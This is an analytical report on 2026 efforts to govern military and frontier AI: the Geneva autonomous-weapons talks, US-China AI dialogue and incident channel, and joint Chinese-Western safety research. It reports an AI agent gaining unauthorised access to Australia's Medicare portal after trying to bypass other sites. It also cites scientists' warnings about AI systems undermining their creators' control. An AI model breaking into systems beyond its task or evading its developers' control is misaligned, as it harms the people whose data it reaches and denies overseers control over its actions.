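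On 22 October an Irish-led coalition of 50 states asked for a strict mandate. The coalition wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama put forward the proposal for a binding treaty within a year.

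The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, suggested two years for a binding protocol. Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations that would leave open whether the result would be binding, although France and Germany had also joined the October call. The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement. According to Semblen, the United States, Russia and Israel argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient.

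### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia immediately blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday, 16 November, because it objected to letting the EU and campaign groups take the floor as observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) describes a similar stand in 2024, when Russia accepted the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting only if observers' participation was restricted.

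The grievance may have been sincere as well as convenient. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says many delegations see the EU as hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza or the attacks on Iran. The conference never adopted its agenda or rules. Delegates met informally all week, and Rauf notes that this kept them from formally reviewing the convention, which was the purpose of the conference.

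*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for binding rules, but his sequence of events fits the shorter reports by news agencies. Early in the week a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and others wanted an "instrument or instruments" instead of a protocol.

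On Friday afternoon of the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, delegates in a closed meeting saw on screen a plan for a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was, since the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is already a framework with protocols under it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that countries outside the convention took no part in the negotiations, and that Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair in protest on the last day. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments, and that Russian and American delegates gathered around Thoeni as the deadline approached.

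The talks ran through the night, and supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions on wording. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with some binding and some non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with no commitment that any of it would be legally binding. Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind.

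Both phrases were gone by half past three. Shortly before five on Saturday, 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028.

Observers disagree about who was to blame. Løvold writes that Russia and the United States both got what they wanted. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats who spoke to the *Guardian* accused Russia of deliberate filibustering and said that the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts can be true, because the American delegation had asked for a longer process towards a non-binding outcome and could remain polite while Russia blocked the talks. If Russia had given way at two in the morning, the Americans might have had to say openly whether they would negotiate prohibitions.

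### Half full or half empty

Thoeni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called the result "a significant achievement", though Nakamitsu conceded to reporters that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and proved that UN disarmament talks could still function. Brazil had proposed the one-year treaty, but its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urged compromise on the last day and said that leaving with no deal would be terrible.

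Campaigners were much harsher. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition against the weapons, called the mandate "watered-down". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said governments could negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. Løvold thinks states serious about the problem will now have to work outside the CCW.

The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023, in which members asked their experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Members have now agreed to write the instrument itself, not only a list of what it might contain. But the agreement changes nothing for a commander deciding what to buy next year, and a government that opposes new law can fulfil the mandate with voluntary guidelines and veto anything stronger in 2028.

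Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as opponents of cluster munitions did. Norway started a separate negotiation in Oslo in 2007 after the CCW failed to agree, and governments adopted a ban the next year. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined it, and in 2023 the United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine, which had not joined either. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatise them and would bind its signatories, but not the countries building most of the weapons. Rauf expects pro-treaty governments to wait for the results of the 2027–2028 talks before deciding whether to move negotiations outside the CCW.

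### Why these weapons are hard to limit

Governments banned blinding lasers before many armies wanted them, but armies are already using AI-assisted weapons. Drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures cited by NPR. Most of those drones were probably under some human control, but the figure gives an idea of how much fighting now depends on weapons that software could make autonomous. In Ukraine, jamming gives both armies a reason to let drones finish attacks by themselves. A Ukrainian commander who gave up that ability while Russian units kept it would lose drones and probably soldiers.

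The states that could build the best weapons would therefore give up the most under a limit, and each of them can veto it. This would be true even if they all disliked the idea of machines that kill on their own. Many smaller countries have no such programmes and can vote for a ban without weakening their militaries, so the 163 votes in favour overstate support among the major military powers.

Inspection is another obstacle. American inspectors could measure a missile at Votkinsk and tell whether the treaty banned it. Two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software requires a person's approval before an attack, and the owner can change that with an update after the inspectors leave. To check properly, an inspector would need the code or the records of real attacks, but a rival could use the code to work out what the drone looks for and how to hide from it. This makes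 Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and exposure about as severe as it can be.

Supporters of a rule can answer that most laws of war have no inspectors. For example, soldiers may not shoot prisoners, but armies do not let rivals inspect their camps. Courts and journalists find some violations afterwards, and commanders are held responsible for them. This is a good argument for having a rule. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, makes the related argument that no one can hold a machine accountable for a violation. But a rule that relies on later investigations gives generals little assurance that the enemy is following it during the war.

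Existing law also leaves a gap, although the United States and Russia say otherwise. It forbids indiscriminate attacks but does not specify how long, or over how large an area, a drone may search before someone must confirm its target. Governments could agree on such limits without settling the moral question of whether a machine should ever decide to kill.

### The blocking states have different governments

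States with different political systems opposed binding law. Russia, the United States and Israel led the opposition. Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted being bound, according to Bot Mutiny and Semblen. European governments that reject Russian views on censorship were still closer to Russia on this question than to Mexico or New Zealand. Most of the opponents have strong armies or large arms industries, and several face a dangerous neighbour.

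Bot Mutiny reports that, on the other side, China and Iran told the conference they supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine did too, although it probably has more use for such weapons than almost any other country. If opposed governance values were the main obstacle, we would expect China to side with Russia, and Britain with Ireland.

In a 2022 paper for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China was offering to give up little. It could also expect Russia to block a treaty, so it gained some goodwill at little risk. Even so, a ban on these weapons would be a start, and other governments could test China's sincerity by proposing one.

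The American government said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the conference, but it still declined to support a treaty. Two governments that refuse a rule for 128 states may still want to know what each other's drones will do near Taiwan.

### Signing voluntarily at the REAIM summits

Governments that find the UN too slow have also met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where each state decides whether to sign a text, so none can veto it. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed that summit's modest "call to action". UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use* wrongly omits China from the countries that endorsed it.

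At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of some 100 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" that included a pledge to keep humans in control of every action concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The United States signed but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China's refusal to sign did not show that it opposed the principle. The organisers had not invited Russia.

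The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bermuda Broadcasting Company (2026). The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. Neither the United States nor China signed. The declaration has 20 non-binding principles. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) lists human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training among them.

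Support fell from roughly 60 per cent of those attending in Seoul to 41 per cent in A Coruña. The change of government in Washington explains part of the fall. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were also uneasy about endorsing more specific policies, even ones without legal force. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a prisoner's dilemma and said that Russia and China were moving very fast. The A Coruña declaration gives its signatories no way to find out whether Russia or China is holding back. Britain signed it in February but still resisted binding rules in Geneva in November.

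## Agreements between the United States and China on AI risk

Neither the United States nor China signed the A Coruña declaration, but they have held intermittent talks on AI since May 2024. No third country can block a bilateral agreement, and the two sides can reach one without accepting each other's language on human rights or sovereignty. By December 2026, the talks had produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI risk, and a promise to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

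### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The only round of talks before Biden left office took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Americans had said beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. Afterwards the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had complained about American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments issued no joint statement.

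Biden and Xi had more success with a narrower subject, the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024 they affirmed that humans should control that decision, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of them, since neither is known to have wanted software to launch missiles. Neither can check whether the other keeps it, and it does not cover software that detects an attack or advises a president how to respond. Still, officials on both sides can quote the same sentence, which they cannot do for some of what the two countries' leaders have reportedly agreed since.

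### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. Relations were tense. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions on Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Two days before Trump landed, American prosecutors unsealed charges against the mayor of a Californian city for acting illegally as an agent of China.

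The leaders nevertheless agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts and finds "a mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) bases the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the Chinese version listed "respect" before both. In Chinese diplomacy that word usually includes respect for the Party's rule and for Beijing's claim to Taiwan, so the two governments can use almost the same slogan and still disagree about values.

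The May meeting led to more talks on AI. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had helped to bring the subject into "a more pragmatic framework". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious about the new channels for dialogue. In July Reuters reported that the governments were planning official AI talks. Asia Times (2026) expected these to focus on the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. It also reported that Chinese commentators said Trump wanted the talks because he feared China was gaining the advantage. In May, however, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that talks were possible because America was ahead.

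### One agreement in two texts

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng prepared for the summit at trade talks in New York on 20 September, where their teams also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

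| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

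The American and Chinese commitments are practically identical except for the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead, but Chinese officials wrote "AI" in their own list a day later, and Xi was still using it in November. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so someone reading the American text literally could think it excludes ordinary models, though Trump evidently means AI in general. The difference in wording should do no harm if the communication channel's rules define what the channel covers.

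Neither government used the word "safety" in these commitments, which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese word *anquan*, meaning both "safety" and "security". Agreeing "to exchange views" is coordination at most, and neither government agreed to test models, limit them or allow inspections.

According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". A collision between two AI-guided drones near Taiwan might therefore be a matter for the military line, the AI channel or both.

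Even this much cooperation was politically awkward. That month, several technology executives had called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that such rules would need cooperation with China, though he wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. Trump called the fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" intended to help the United States.

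Xi told Trump at the summit that they could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Kratsios accepted the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which was consistent with Trump's speech to the UN the same week. A channel for communicating about incidents fits that position unusually well because it does not restrict any models.

### What Shenzhen added

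On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue than the September texts had. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", The Straits Times reports. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

Exchanging test methods is partly a political matter because the two governments test for different things. China requires companies to put public chatbots through a security assessment, which includes checks for politically forbidden content. American officials would learn nothing from those checks and would have good reason not to endorse them. The exchange could work if both sides limited it to named hazards, such as help with cyberattacks or pathogens.

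Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Beijing announced afterwards that Xi had called for more "communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The announcement did not mention military decisions, the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

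The next day Bessent gave a fuller account on American television. He described the understanding in several ways, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human.

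These promises differ. The first would apply to a drone that picks out a truck, while the other two might allow it if a general had approved the wider offensive. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets drawn up by software is involved, but may not exercise much judgement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

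Beijing's account therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the military understanding. Bessent's version is plausible because Xi accepted human control over nuclear weapons use in 2024 and China has proposed banning some fully autonomous weapons. But the White House also announced that Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence", and Chinese officials have not used the term. Until Beijing publishes something similar, the understanding is best treated as an American account of a private conversation.

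It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. IANS had read the September wording as referring to the Shenzhen summit itself, and Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. If the leaders' conversation counts as the exchange, they met the deadline. But neither Beijing's account nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a working session on AI risk or an exchange of test methods. The leaders had an hour in which they also had to discuss Iran, trade and Taiwan, so they are very unlikely to have compared ways of evaluating models.

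### If the Medicare portal had been Chinese

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement, but hardly any of its details are public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

One case shows why those details matter. In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

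Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. If the agent had instead entered a Chinese health insurance portal and Chinese investigators had found it in July, they would have seen an intruder working from an American company's systems inside a government database of medical records. American intelligence would have been an obvious suspect, and China might have retaliated against a hospital system or a cloud provider for something no American official had ordered or heard of.

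To prevent that, the two governments would first need to agree on a threshold for sending an alert. The American proposal in New York covered incidents that amount to national security threats. Washington might well have decided that a breach with minor effects didn't qualify, while Beijing would have counted any foreign entry into a state database. A threshold based on damage also fails early in an incident, when nobody yet knows the damage. A better threshold would specify the type of event, such as an AI system entering another country's government systems or critical infrastructure without permission. This would also exclude political speech. Otherwise Chinese officials could report an American chatbot's answer about Tiananmen as an "AI incident", and American officials would soon stop reading the alerts.

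Each side also needs a contact point staffed day and night by people who can reach both technical experts and senior officials. Bessent and He, who have led the preparations so far, are mainly responsible for economic policy. Their frequent meetings help, but a finance ministry is not well suited to receiving reports of a runaway AI agent, especially at night.

A crisis hotline is useful only if both sides answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused the call. For AI incidents, both governments could promise that their duty offices will acknowledge every message, even when political leaders are not speaking. Acknowledging a message would not mean accepting the sender's explanation.

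The message itself could be short. In the imagined case, Chinese investigators would have needed to know:

- when the agent entered, from which network addresses, and whether it or any copy was still running
- what task its user had given it, and whether any person or government had told it to break in
- which records it had read, copied or changed, and where the copies were
- how it got in, so that they could close the gap
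- which other Chinese systems it had tried.

The last point matters because, according to an International Business Times headline, OpenAI's agent had already tried to bypass other websites before it broke into the portal.

China would not have needed the model's weights, its training methods or the company's full safety records, so the trade-off between reassurance and exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe is milder here than in an inspection. But an alert still reveals that a model can break into a certain kind of system, and the flaw it used may also exist on American sites. The sender could give the defenders enough information to repair the portal without describing the exact steps the model took.

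The timing of an alert is harder to get right than its content, because the company has to tell its own government before that government can tell the rival, and either step can be delayed. A rule that Washington must alert Beijing within 24 hours would not have helped if Washington knew nothing for three months. The channel therefore depends on each country requiring its developers to report incidents promptly. If a developer fails to notice what its agent has done, only better monitoring would help.

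Governments have set such deadlines for other dangers. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments including those of the United States and China joined a convention that requires immediate notice of nuclear accidents likely to affect other countries. It lists the facts to report and requires each member to name a contact point. Neither agreement guarantees that governments will report honestly, but other countries can detect radiation that crosses their borders. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident. An AI agent that quietly copies records may leave no sign that an outsider recognises, so the country that released it could more easily stay silent.

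### False and self-serving reports

A government could also misuse the channel. It might blame a rogue agent for a break-in that its own spies carried out, or exaggerate an incident to persuade its rival to halt a valuable project. It might send an alert just to find out how much the other side knew.

The reporting channel would quickly become unreliable if Beijing used it to pass off deliberate attacks as accidents. Suppose that American systems suffer 100 serious intrusions by Chinese AI agents, 20 accidental and 80 deliberate. If Beijing reports all 20 accidents and disguises 8 attacks as accidents, 20 of its 28 reports are true, or about 71 per cent. If it disguises 40 attacks, only 20 of its 60 reports are true. An American official who receives one of those 60 should assume that it is probably a lie, even though Beijing has reported every real accident honestly.

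The best protection is to demand details that the victim can check. Australian officials could compare an account of the agent's entry with the portal's access records, including times and network addresses. If the account gave 10 June as the date the agent stopped, but the records showed it active on the 15th, officials would know something was wrong. Access records are much weaker evidence of intent, since a deliberate attack and an agent's improvisation can leave the same traces. The two sides could allow follow-up questions and requests to preserve evidence, and neither should treat an alert as proof of who was responsible.

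Confidentiality would help honest governments to report. If Washington expected Beijing to publish every alert as proof of American recklessness, it would send as few as possible. Donald Henderson got poor Soviet smallpox vaccine improved by raising the problem privately. But victims, such as people whose medical records an AI agent had copied, would still need to know, and a government should not be able to use the confidential channel as an excuse for not telling them.

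### Chips and cyberattacks

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The most advanced Nvidia chip China could still buy under licence was the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind.

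Bessent denied that such competition would affect the understanding on military AI. There is some precedent for his view, since Washington and Moscow used their hotline while both were building more missiles. China had also gone ahead with the summit despite the new restrictions on chips. The September agreement did not promise China more chips, so the restrictions did not violate it.

Export controls could discourage the reporting of AI incidents. If a Chinese laboratory rented restricted American chips through a data centre in another country and one of its AI agents escaped its control there, a full report would reveal where the laboratory was getting its computing power. American officials could then use the report to cut off the supply. The laboratory would have a strong reason to hide the incident from Beijing, and Beijing would have a similar reason to hide it from Washington. The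 two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing not to use incident reports to enforce export controls. However, Congress might object, and American officials would find it hard to disregard what they had learned.

Beijing can also suspend safety talks to protest an unrelated issue. In August 2022 it halted cooperation with the United States on drug smuggling and climate change because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. It could suspend the AI dialogue in response to a future round of chip controls, especially as the same officials negotiate on trade and AI.

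In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent also said that America's technical lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. This worry has some basis, since the attacker in South Korea that autumn reportedly used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. But the use of a Chinese model does not show who is behind an attack. A criminal in a third country may run a Chinese open-weight model without the knowledge of its developer or the Chinese government.

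Reporting such attacks would be a good early use of the channel. An American alert could name the model, describe which safeguards had failed, and give Beijing technical evidence to pass to the developer. The alert would not recall the copies already in circulation, but it might lead the developer to test its next model more carefully. An accusation on television gives a Chinese official far less to act on and invites the reply that the agent in the Australian portal was American.

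### How analysts read the talks

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, is sceptical. In September it described the coming summit as a "maintenance check" on earlier promises and advised Washington to avoid strategic concessions (Heritage Foundation, 2026). *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Heritage Foundation, 2026), its analysis of the May meeting, found strategic competition unchanged and predicted that future talks would manage tensions rather than resolve core conflicts. That is probably right, but two states can set up a channel for incidents without resolving their core conflicts, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline in 1963.

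Liu's point about ambiguity is more troubling for the AI agreement. Two governments can both praise "strategic stability" for years without having to act on it, but after an incident they must decide within hours what they agreed to. If American officials give notice only of threats to national security while Chinese officials expect notice of any intrusion, the first real case may leave Chinese officials feeling deceived and trusting the channel less than if the two sides had never announced one.

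Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more hopeful after the Washington summit. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story, he calls the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management "an effort to make that stability more durable and institutionalized". Durability matters because so much of the relationship currently depends on Trump and Xi, and an AI channel would have to work after one of them had left power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would avoid trouble while both men stayed in power.

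Cooperation against drugs gives Wang's view some support. In September Beijing reported that Chinese and American police had recently solved several cases together and caught dozens of suspects. The two countries did this without agreeing on how courts or police should treat people. However, China had suspended this kind of cooperation in 2022, so even useful contacts between officials last only while their leaders allow them.

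George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, thinks farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips. He told Ng that the two sides may start with something easy to build trust. Soybean sales might improve the mood, but neither government would learn from them how to answer a warning about an AI agent. The channel for such warnings could also start small. The two governments could name their duty offices, exchange a test message, and then rehearse an invented incident that involves no company secrets.

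Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they still have tariff cuts to finalise. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new chip restrictions could test the truce between them. Announcing in Miami who will answer messages on the AI channel, and within how many hours, would be more useful than another statement about human control.

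## Joint safety research between Chinese and Western scientists

Chinese and Western scientists were working together on AI safety before their governments held talks about it. They write papers together, sign joint warnings about advanced AI, and have started to study how one country could check whether another is keeping its promises. Most of this work does not need a president's approval, so it continued while relations between Washington and Beijing were poor.

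### Papers written together

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has stayed ahead, but a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign author.

The co-authorship data exclude 2023 and 2024, for which records were incomplete, so they end just before AI became a subject for summits. A paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts twice, once for China and once for Britain. Co-authorship also does not show how sensitive the work was.

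Later figures cover each country's output but not joint papers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese one. Chinese output grew by 365 per cent over the period and American output by 66 per cent. Russia is not among the top ten countries, where Japan is last with 931 articles. The count includes only English-language articles, so it probably understates Chinese and Russian output. *Still a drop in the bucket*, also from Emerging Technology Observatory, adds that safety is a small part of AI research in both America and China, and that Chinese authors are less prominent in it than in AI research generally.

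Researchers also use each other's models. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*, an analysis of NeurIPS conference papers, found Alibaba's Qwen in 63 papers with authors from American organisations. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI at George Washington University, calls the two countries' AI ecosystems "inextricably enmeshed".

### Five joint statements

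The best-known joint warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started this Track II series in October 2023. It is a successor in spirit to the Pugwash conferences.

At the first meeting, near Oxford, the scientists agreed in general terms that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could endanger humanity. In Beijing in March 2024, according to IDAIS, they wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. They presented these "red lines" to senior Chinese officials, who reportedly responded enthusiastically.

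In Venice that September, the scientists proposed enforcement measures in a statement that appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines, and states could refuse market access to those who broke global standards. The scientists also asked for more funding for verification research. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned that some AI systems already showed a tendency to undermine their creators' control, and called for an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

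The fifth statement, from London in April 2026, covers more immediate dangers. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write those thresholds into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Their immediate priority in biology was compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

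These statements are much more precise than most of what governments have signed, partly because they are not binding. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, signed the Beijing red lines, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Both companies have since built models with strong hacking abilities. Whether those models cross the line on cyberattacks depends on how the line is defined, and nobody has the authority to decide that.

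The signatories are also a small group who are unusually worried about AI risk. Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all four statements from 2023 to 2025. The statements show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a text, but not how many of their colleagues would support it.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, continuing through the pandemic and two changes of American president. In 2024 they published a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, which they updated in January 2026. Yaqi Li, a recent graduate, discusses this history in a prize essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). He thinks such work survived because private foundations paid for it, whereas climate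 cooperation depended on sponsorship from political leaders and shrank when they withdrew it. But he admits that few of the results reach policymakers. In Washington, the people who attend these dialogues mostly belong to different professional circles from those who brief Congress on AI.

The widest joint project is a research agenda that Singapore organises. The 2025 edition had 88 signatories from 11 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all writing as individuals. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes took part, but nobody from the American institute did.

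No Russian institution appears among the Singapore contributors or the signatories of the first four IDAIS statements. The war in Ukraine may be one reason, since many Western universities cut ties with Russian ones in 2022. Russia also has fewer researchers in the field and no laboratory near the frontier, so organisers may have seen less need to invite them. The UN's scientific panel does have a Russian member, but it reviews research rather than conducting it.

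### A Chinese counterpart with no testers of its own

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's contact point for foreign safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as China's way of joining international talks among the institutes.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the institute as a coalition of existing organisations, with a listed address and telephone number at Tsinghua. Its main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the American and British institutes, it does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Their tests range from whether a model's answers harm China's image to whether it can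 advise users on making dangerous chemicals. A British tester who wanted to compare results on chemicals would therefore have to find a member that runs those tests and ask for that part of its work.

The association was still mainly arranging conversations in 2026. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that it organised a private meeting on evaluation and standards in Shanghai on 18 July. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* finds that Beijing still lacks "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator" and that several ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake. Washington has a similar problem. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up classified testing for cyber capabilities, but the process is voluntary and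 several agencies want to lead it.

Western scientists have reason to ask how independent their Chinese partners are. The association's leaders say the government supports them. Singer and colleagues find this credible, but the exact relationship is unclear. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to a ministry and provides testing services to the arms industry. Li writes that Western researchers have to consider whether a Chinese co-author is giving a personal view or the state's.

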